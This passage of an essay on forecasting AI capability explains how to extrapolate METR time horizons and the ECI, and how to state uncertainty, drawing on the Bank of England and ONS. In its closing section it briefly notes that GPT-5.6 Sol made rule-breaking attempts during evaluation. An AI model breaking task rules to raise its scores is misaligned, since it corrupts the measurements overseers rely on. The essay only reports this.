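The effect on the industry's frontier is smaller because other companies keep working. In one edition of the ECI, OpenAI's best model was two points ahead of Anthropic's in September. If OpenAI had stopped while Anthropic continued at 15 points a year, Anthropic would have caught up in under two months and the frontier would then have resumed its rise. The pause could have set the frontier back by about two points at most, however long it lasted. If an agreement stopped every company, the loss would grow every month.

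Shelving a finished model changes what the public sees without undoing the progress, so a forecaster should assume a longer delay between training and release but keep the same growth rate. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI. If Astra included the gains from the shelved model, the public series was delayed by only about a month. In that case, a forecaster who read the delay as slower progress would have lowered the trend for no reason. The release doesn't show how much the September pause slowed progress, since OpenAI may have done most of the training beforehand.

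A measure taken during training would help to separate the two effects. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a company can record it whether or not it releases the model. But a base model has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so this series would not have shown the August pause.

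### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technology allows. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts already allowed for non-technical delays, although some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. A reader who wants the actual probability of a milestone M has to allow for a deliberate slowdown S:

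P(M) = P(S) · P(M | S) + (1 − P(S)) · P(M | no S)

In November, the group's members gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 without a slowdown. If we take the midpoint, 50%, and assume a 40% chance of a slowdown that would reduce the probability to 10%, the unconditional forecast is 0.4 · 0.1 + 0.6 · 0.5, or 34%. Two people who agree about the technology can still disagree about this forecast because they expect different chances of a slowdown. The chance of a slowdown isn't negligible. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes a new essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the laws he thinks would be needed to pace AI development.

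Conditional forecasts are useful for decisions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that officials who are told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learn little about what they could do to change that chance. They recommend asking how a forecast would differ under different policies.

Even then, the answer may not give the effect of the policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates conditional questions from causal ones for this reason. Companies are most likely to pause when a model turns out to be unexpectedly capable or hard to control. Dangerous capabilities could therefore be more common in years with pauses than in years without them, even if every pause slowed progress. To estimate the effect, the forecaster has to compare a pause with no pause while holding the models' capability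 fixed. A causal model can do this by changing one input, if the model describes the effect correctly.

A conditional forecast is also hard to score. If Automated Coders don't arrive on time, the forecasters can reply that OpenAI's pauses had already violated the condition. Losing a few weeks would explain a similar delay, but not one of two years, so forecasters should say in advance how large a slowdown voids the forecast.

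### Asking a panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, runs a standing panel on AI. About once a month, it sends questions to several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, and to superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For a quantity such as METR's time horizon, panellists give a median, percentiles on either side of it, and their reasons. Asking the same people repeatedly shows how their views change, and precise questions with fixed dates let the institute score the answers later.

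The institute usually reports the median answer, which limits the effect of a few wild guesses but also hides the views of a minority who expect a sudden change. If 30% of panellists expect a sharp speed-up and the rest expect the old pace, the median stays close to the old pace. The spread of answers is therefore as important as the median when the trend may have shifted.

Precise questions matter because answers to vague ones are unstable. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. In the same survey, the forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two outcomes sound similar. Wording the same question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

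An individual expert's views can also be unstable. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecaster said their views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked the numbers and found that they were close to Lifland's. The forecaster added that these views weren't very stable on reflection.

### The record so far

The expert panel's median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, with more than seven months left in the year. Growing from there to 3.4 hours takes 0.13 doublings, or about 17 days at a doubling time of 131 days. Even the slowest of METR's three rates, a doubling every 196.5 days, would give about seven hours by the end of the year. Another figure in circulation for Claude Mythos Preview, about four hours, is already above the panel's median. The median was almost certainly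 too low, though the size of the error depends on which of METR's task suites the question uses.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience with simple extrapolation. It estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months. Newer models exceeded the faster trend as well. The first estimate implies a 2.8-fold increase in a year and the second almost sixfold, so anyone who planned with the first would have underestimated task length by a factor of two within a year.

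Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has published more checkable predictions than most. His *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely to come true. He later revised his view of progress in 2026 upwards. As *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains, he had expected 50% horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He found them to be about 20 times as long, an error of more than two doublings. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. His errors were therefore largest for the kind of work that companies can most easily train AI to do.

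Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a factor of about 1.7. His doubts about Anthropic's prediction may still prove right, since faster research in November doesn't mean extremely powerful AI will exist within months.

#### AI 2027 as a forecast

*AI 2027* went wrong in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures with reality and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update gave 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the Automated Coder arrives 1.75 years after publication, so at a pace p it would arrive at

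2025.25 + 1.75 / p

which is July 2027 at 75%, October 2027 at 70% and March 2027 at 90%.

The grade depends on how one averages and which measures one includes. The February data gave 58% to 66% when the graders averaged over categories, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over individual predictions. Second Thoughts objected that the uplift from AI was only 17% of the predicted value at the time, and that the overall grade mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. That estimate combines METR's measurements with its very uncertain 80% figure, so it is much weaker evidence than the revenue figure. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly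 from June to October than the scenario predicts, as *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues.

The AI 2027 scenario was not quite a median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they accepted some loss of plausibility to include more detail. The section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was close to reality, but the section on mid-2026 describes China's government merging the country's AI projects, which hasn't happened.

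#### Judgement against extrapolation

On benchmark measures, forecasters who expected the fast trend to slow have mostly done worse in 2026 than those who extended it. The expert panel and Greenblatt were too cautious, and the best ECI estimates for September came from extending the recent growth rate. But extrapolation only worked well with a recent estimation window, and choosing that window takes judgement. The UK institute's first trend line was as wrong as the experts were. For practical work, however, the available company data favour the more cautious forecasters.

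The causal models have a shorter record. Their most important test so far is the November speed-up, which was very unlikely under the AI Futures Model. However, that model did include the mechanism that METR says caused the speed-up, which a fitted line does not. In 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. METR's result makes this look more likely, but it is inconclusive because it shows a doubling at only one company.

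Forecasts can also look right or wrong long before they resolve. In August, Lifland was glad he had overruled his old model, because his median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate to him than the model's median of December 2028. Three months later, he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Both dates for the coder are still in the future, so neither forecast counts as a success yet.

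There are too few resolved forecasts to establish who forecasts better. The panel's median, both of the UK institute's doubling times, Greenblatt's estimate and the August version of the AI Futures Model were all too slow. If the five errors were independent and each forecast had an even chance of being too slow, this would happen one time in 32. But they are not independent, because one unusually fast year could have caused them all, and a slow 2027 could reverse the ranking. Distinguishing a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from a coin toss takes about 47 independent questions, for a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the most important questions, such as when AI will be able to replace human researchers, can resolve only once.

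## Stating how much less reliable the forecast is

So few AI forecasts have resolved that readers can't judge a new one by the forecaster's record and have to rely on the uncertainty stated with it. This uncertainty is usually a range from a single fitted line, which leaves out many of the ways the forecast could be wrong.

### Four sources of error

A projected time horizon can miss the true one for four reasons:

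- *Measurement error*: the last observed value is wrong.
- *Parameter error*: there are too few data points to pin down the line's slope and level.
- *Model error*: the forecaster chose the wrong type of curve or the wrong estimation window.
- *A future shift*: the line described the past correctly, but the trend changes after the last observation.

Central banks face similar problems. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) mentions unreliable data, shocks whose type and duration are unclear, and limited knowledge of how the economy works.

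Forecasters usually calculate a prediction interval from the scatter of past points around the line, which includes measurement error, and from the number and spacing of those points, which determine the parameter error. The formula assumes that the chosen line is correct, so it ignores the other lines the forecaster might have fitted and any change after the data end. It also assumes that every point is equally noisy. METR's newest values are much noisier than its older ones, so when a forecast starts from the newest value, the interval is too narrow even to cover measurement error.

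We can estimate the first two errors for the December 2026 forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for that model's horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, so its standard deviation is about 0.93 doublings. The uncertainty in METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 contributes a standard deviation of about 0.24 doublings. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(0.93² + 0.24²), or 0.96 doublings. One doubling is therefore a reasonable total for a forecast from a single line, and rounding up leaves a little room for the scatter of individual models.

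### Combining the three projections

The three estimation windows gave projections of 35, 59 and 127 hours. A *mixture* includes model error by giving each projection a probability of being right. Suppose the forecaster chooses weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If m_i is the base-2 logarithm of projection i, w_i its weight and s_i its standard deviation, the mixture has

centre m̄ = Σ w_i · m_i

variance = Σ w_i · s_i² + Σ w_i · (m_i − m̄)²

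The first sum in the variance is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew which line was right. The second comes from the differences between the lines' forecasts.

| Projection | log₂ | Weight | Squared distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 hours | 5.13 | 0.2 | 1.09 |
| 59 hours | 5.88 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 127 hours | 6.99 | 0.4 | 0.66 |

The centre is 6.17, or about 72 hours. With an error of one doubling in each projection, the variance is 1 + 0.52 = 1.52 and the standard deviation is 1.23 doublings. If we treat the mixture as a normal distribution, its 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of about three. (The exact interval is almost the same.)

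| Forecast | Centre | 80% interval | Chance of exceeding 127 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127-hour line alone | 127 hours | 52 to 309 hours | 50% |
| Mixture | 72 hours | 24 to 216 hours | 26% |

The mixture has a wider interval and a lower centre than the 127-hour projection. A forecaster who only widened the interval around that projection would still give a 50% chance of exceeding 127 hours, about twice the chance the mixture gives. Adding "this is uncertain" to a forecast from the steepest line also leaves its centre too high.

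The weights are a judgement, so the result should also be reported with other weights. Equal weights lower the centre to 64 hours and change the interval to 21–196 hours. The disagreement between the lines grows with time, while the error in the starting value stays the same. With these weights, the disagreement exceeds that error after about 13 months.

The mixture still doesn't account for a possible future shift. If the forecaster adds a 10% chance that a shift raises the December horizon by one doubling and a 10% chance that it lowers it by one, the variance rises by 0.2 and the interval widens to 23–231 hours. The change is small because the starting value is already very uncertain. However, there is even less data to support those two probabilities than there is for the weights.

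### The Bank of England's fan charts

Since 1996 the Bank of England has published *fan charts*, which surround a central forecast with shaded bands that widen over time. The original design could also show lopsided risks. It joined two halves of bell curves, with standard deviation s₁ below the most likely value and s₂ above it, so the probability of a result above that value was

s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

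An AI forecaster who sees more room for fast progress than for slow progress could use a larger standard deviation above the most likely value than below it. For example, a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings above and one doubling below would put 60% of the probability above the most likely value.

Former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank's forecasting in April 2024. He found that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and recommended eliminating them, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. In Bank of England (2024), the Bank committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations. But in October 2025, Dhami and colleagues announced that the Bank would keep the charts "for now", base them on past forecast errors, and express its views about the balance of risks in words.

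The Bank of England's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* states that the charts "do not attempt to represent the skew of risks". According to the July 2026 edition, the charts' width reflects forecast errors from 2004 to mid-2025, a period that includes the financial crisis, the pandemic and the 2022 energy shock. Intervals based on past forecast errors therefore cover all four sources of error, provided that future shifts are about as large and frequent as past ones. This is their main advantage over an interval from one fitted line.

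The disadvantage is that readers have to look elsewhere for the direction of the risks. In July 2026 the Bank's rate-setting committee thought strong inflationary pressure was a greater risk than weak pressure. The fan didn't show this, but the two scenarios beside it did. The central projection for inflation in the third quarter of 2027 was 2.6%, compared with 2.4% in the milder scenario and 4.1% in the adverse one. By November, energy prices had risen again, and the Bank projected inflation of around 5% for the second quarter of 2027.

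The Bank's April 2026 report contained three scenarios and no central forecast, which had happened only once before in recent memory, in May 2020. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, objects in *Central reservations* that scenarios can't provide a baseline probability distribution. He defends fan charts because they reminded readers that a single number is fragile. He blames part of the charts' poor reputation on the way the Bank mixed statistics about past errors with ad hoc judgements.

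A probability forecast is *well calibrated* if, for example, its 80% intervals contain the result about 80% of the time. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the Bank of England's fan charts were relatively well calibrated for inflation and less so for GDP.

AI forecasters can build a crude fan chart in the same way. In the five earlier ECI trials, forecasts based on the past year's growth had a root mean square error of 1.7 points over roughly four months, which suggests an 80% interval of about 2.1 points either side. That interval is too narrow because the trials used scores that Epoch AI had already revised, in one case by more than 2.1 points. To keep a proper record, forecasters need to save each forecast and the data behind it on the day they make it. The Bank of England now publishes reviews of its own errors, beginning with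 its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

### The UK's missing employment figures

Fan charts show uncertainty about the future, but a forecaster may also have to warn readers that the latest data are unreliable. The UK's Office for National Statistics had to give such a warning in 2023 about its Labour Force Survey, the main household survey behind official employment and unemployment estimates. According to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*, the response rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023.

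*UK statistics office to publish adjusted version of jobless rate* reports that ONS had noticed that fewer working people were replying and that the results disagreed with tax data and surveys of employers. The answers were therefore probably missing not at random, which can bias the estimates as well as make them noisier, so a wider interval around the old estimate would not have been enough.

On October 13, 2023, ONS issued a statement about falling response rates, *Partial rescheduling of UK labour market statistics* (2023). It moved the survey release from October 17 to October 24 to allow time for what an ONS notice called "the best possible estimates". It then suspended the survey estimates, citing "quality concerns", and published a substitute series.

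Diamond (2023), a letter from the head of ONS to a parliamentary committee, explains how the office made the substitute. It took the last survey estimates it still trusted, for April to June 2023, and applied the growth rates of administrative data:

estimate now = last survey estimate × (administrative figure now / administrative figure then)

The administrative data were payroll records for employment and counts of benefit claimants for unemployment. This bridge model assumes that each administrative count grows by the same percentage as the figure it is used to estimate. That assumption fails if, for instance, self-employment changes, because payroll records leave out the self-employed.

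ONS labelled the new figures "experimental statistics" and withheld the unadjusted survey results for June to August, according to FE News' *October Labour Market 2023* (2023). It also cancelled *Working and workless households in the UK*, a release that depended on the survey. The Office for Statistics Regulation published its own assessment, *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* (2023), in November.

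*How ONS is improving the Labour Force Survey* (McKeown, 2024) describes how the survey estimates returned in February 2024 with more up-to-date population information. ONS continued to warn users, later telling them to expect "more instability" while it changed how it collected the data, and said that a replacement survey might not take over until 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *UK statisticians warn of fresh delay to new labor market data* (2024) reports that the problems made it hard for the Bank of England to judge how tight the labour market was.

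The changed label and the separate series are most worth copying because they let users of the ONS figures see which estimates came from the survey and which from the substitute. By contrast, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics carried old rents forward in October 2025, the filled values went into the official index and distorted it for months. An AI forecaster who estimates a missing time horizon from the ECI should mark the estimate differently on the chart and leave it out when fitting the next trend line.

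### METR's warnings about its own estimates

METR put its most prominent warning on the time-horizon tracker itself. When it added Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it also added the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Readers can apply this limit without knowing any statistics, but they can't tell from it how far off a value below 16 hours might be.

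METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. The intervals therefore account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, which METR, in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, considers the largest source of uncertainty. They don't account for uncertainty about the choice of curve or for errors in the human task times.

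The table shows how some of the alternatives change the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The last column extends each value to December 4, 2026, with the same doubling time of 130.8 days.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | December projection |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 11 h 59 min | 59 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | 45 hours |
| Corrected for errors in task times | 7 h 38 min | 38 hours |
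| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 36 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task times | 5 h 20 min | 26 hours |

Counting every short task as a success lowers the model's 50% horizon, even though it improves the model's record. Under METR's S-curve, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, so the shallower curve crosses 50% too late. It also makes the 80% horizon too short, and removing the failures almost doubles that horizon to over two hours.

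Correcting for errors in task times takes an indirect method. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true task length. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR added further noise to the task times, λ times as much variance as they already contained, and measured how the horizon changed. It fitted

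horizon with added noise / original horizon = exp(β · λ)

and then set λ to −1 to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the horizon by 36%. The note treats the correction as very uncertain and can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

The private-task result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. Almost all of the difference from the published value came from a few public machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate, so the result is only weak evidence that the published value is too high.

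All of these alternatives lie inside METR's published interval but below its central estimate, so, as with the mixture, the forecaster may need to move the centre as well as widen the range. The trend line may also need to change, because the correction for task times made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Applying it to every model would therefore reduce the estimate of recent growth as well as the starting value.

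About nine months after the time-horizon paper appeared, METR also published a list of common misreadings, written by one of the paper's main authors. He writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, officially 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are slightly more precise because their results are correlated, but he still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He also warns against applying the results to other kinds of work. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, which METR's suite is too small to measure.

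He stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection that AI would reach one-month tasks in 2030, because an error in one model's horizon hardly affects a trend that covers several orders of magnitude. But that reasoning applies only to measurement error. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 with even the slowest of METR's January doubling times gives one-month tasks in early 2028. The 2030 projection now looks late because recent models rose above the old trend line, and measuring the earlier models more precisely would not have removed that risk.

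### Which warnings reach the public

Some press coverage includes these cautions. The Decoder's headline mentioned METR's difficulty in measuring Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Lee reported the full interval for Opus 4.6 and concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Lee also quoted METR's Joel Becker, who said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. The 14.5-hour figure was already out of date, because METR had corrected it to 12 hours in March.

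The success rate is easier to leave out. Lee's opening list gives each horizon as the length of task a model "could complete", without adding that the model would fail half the time. Epoch AI's summary line made a similar mistake. Some early reports also changed METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up. These few examples suggest that a warning is most likely to be repeated when it is a number attached to the estimate. A forecaster should therefore put the success rate and the interval in the same sentence as the central figure, since readers may never see a separate page of limitations.

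### What a usable forecast states

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge a forecast made with old or incomplete data. The table gives them for the December 2026 example, as a forecaster could have written them in March.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Last observation | Claude Opus 4.6, released February 5, 2026: 12 hours at 50% success (95% interval 5.3 to 66), on METR's January suite with the March correction |
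| Values filled in, and how | None; no estimates from other measures |
| Data window | Trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024, weighted 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Conditions | Public models only, tasks like METR's, no industry-wide pause |
| Interval | Centre 72 hours, 80% interval 24 to 216, with no allowance for a later shift |
| Result that would change the forecast | A December value near 40 or 200 hours on a comparable suite |

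The second item should also cover disputed and withheld evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a forecaster should say how rule-breaking attempts were counted in the chosen horizon. A forecaster who relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic should mention that the company redacted much of the evidence about causes.

Stating the conditions a forecast assumes helps readers work out why it missed. Taylor notes that much of the Bank of England's largest recent error in forecasting inflation, in late 2022, came from energy prices and other global factors that differed from its assumptions. Because the Bank had stated those assumptions, its staff could later put the actual prices into the old models and separate that part of the error from the rest.

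The last item matters because almost any result between 24 and 216 hours would seem to confirm the forecast. The forecaster can calculate in advance how a result would change the weights by multiplying each line's weight by the result's probability density under that line, then rescaling the weights to add up to one. With an error of one doubling in each projection, a December result of 40 hours would reduce the weight on the fastest line from 0.4 to 0.16, and 200 hours would raise it to 0.78. The weights should move less if the new measurement is as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6.
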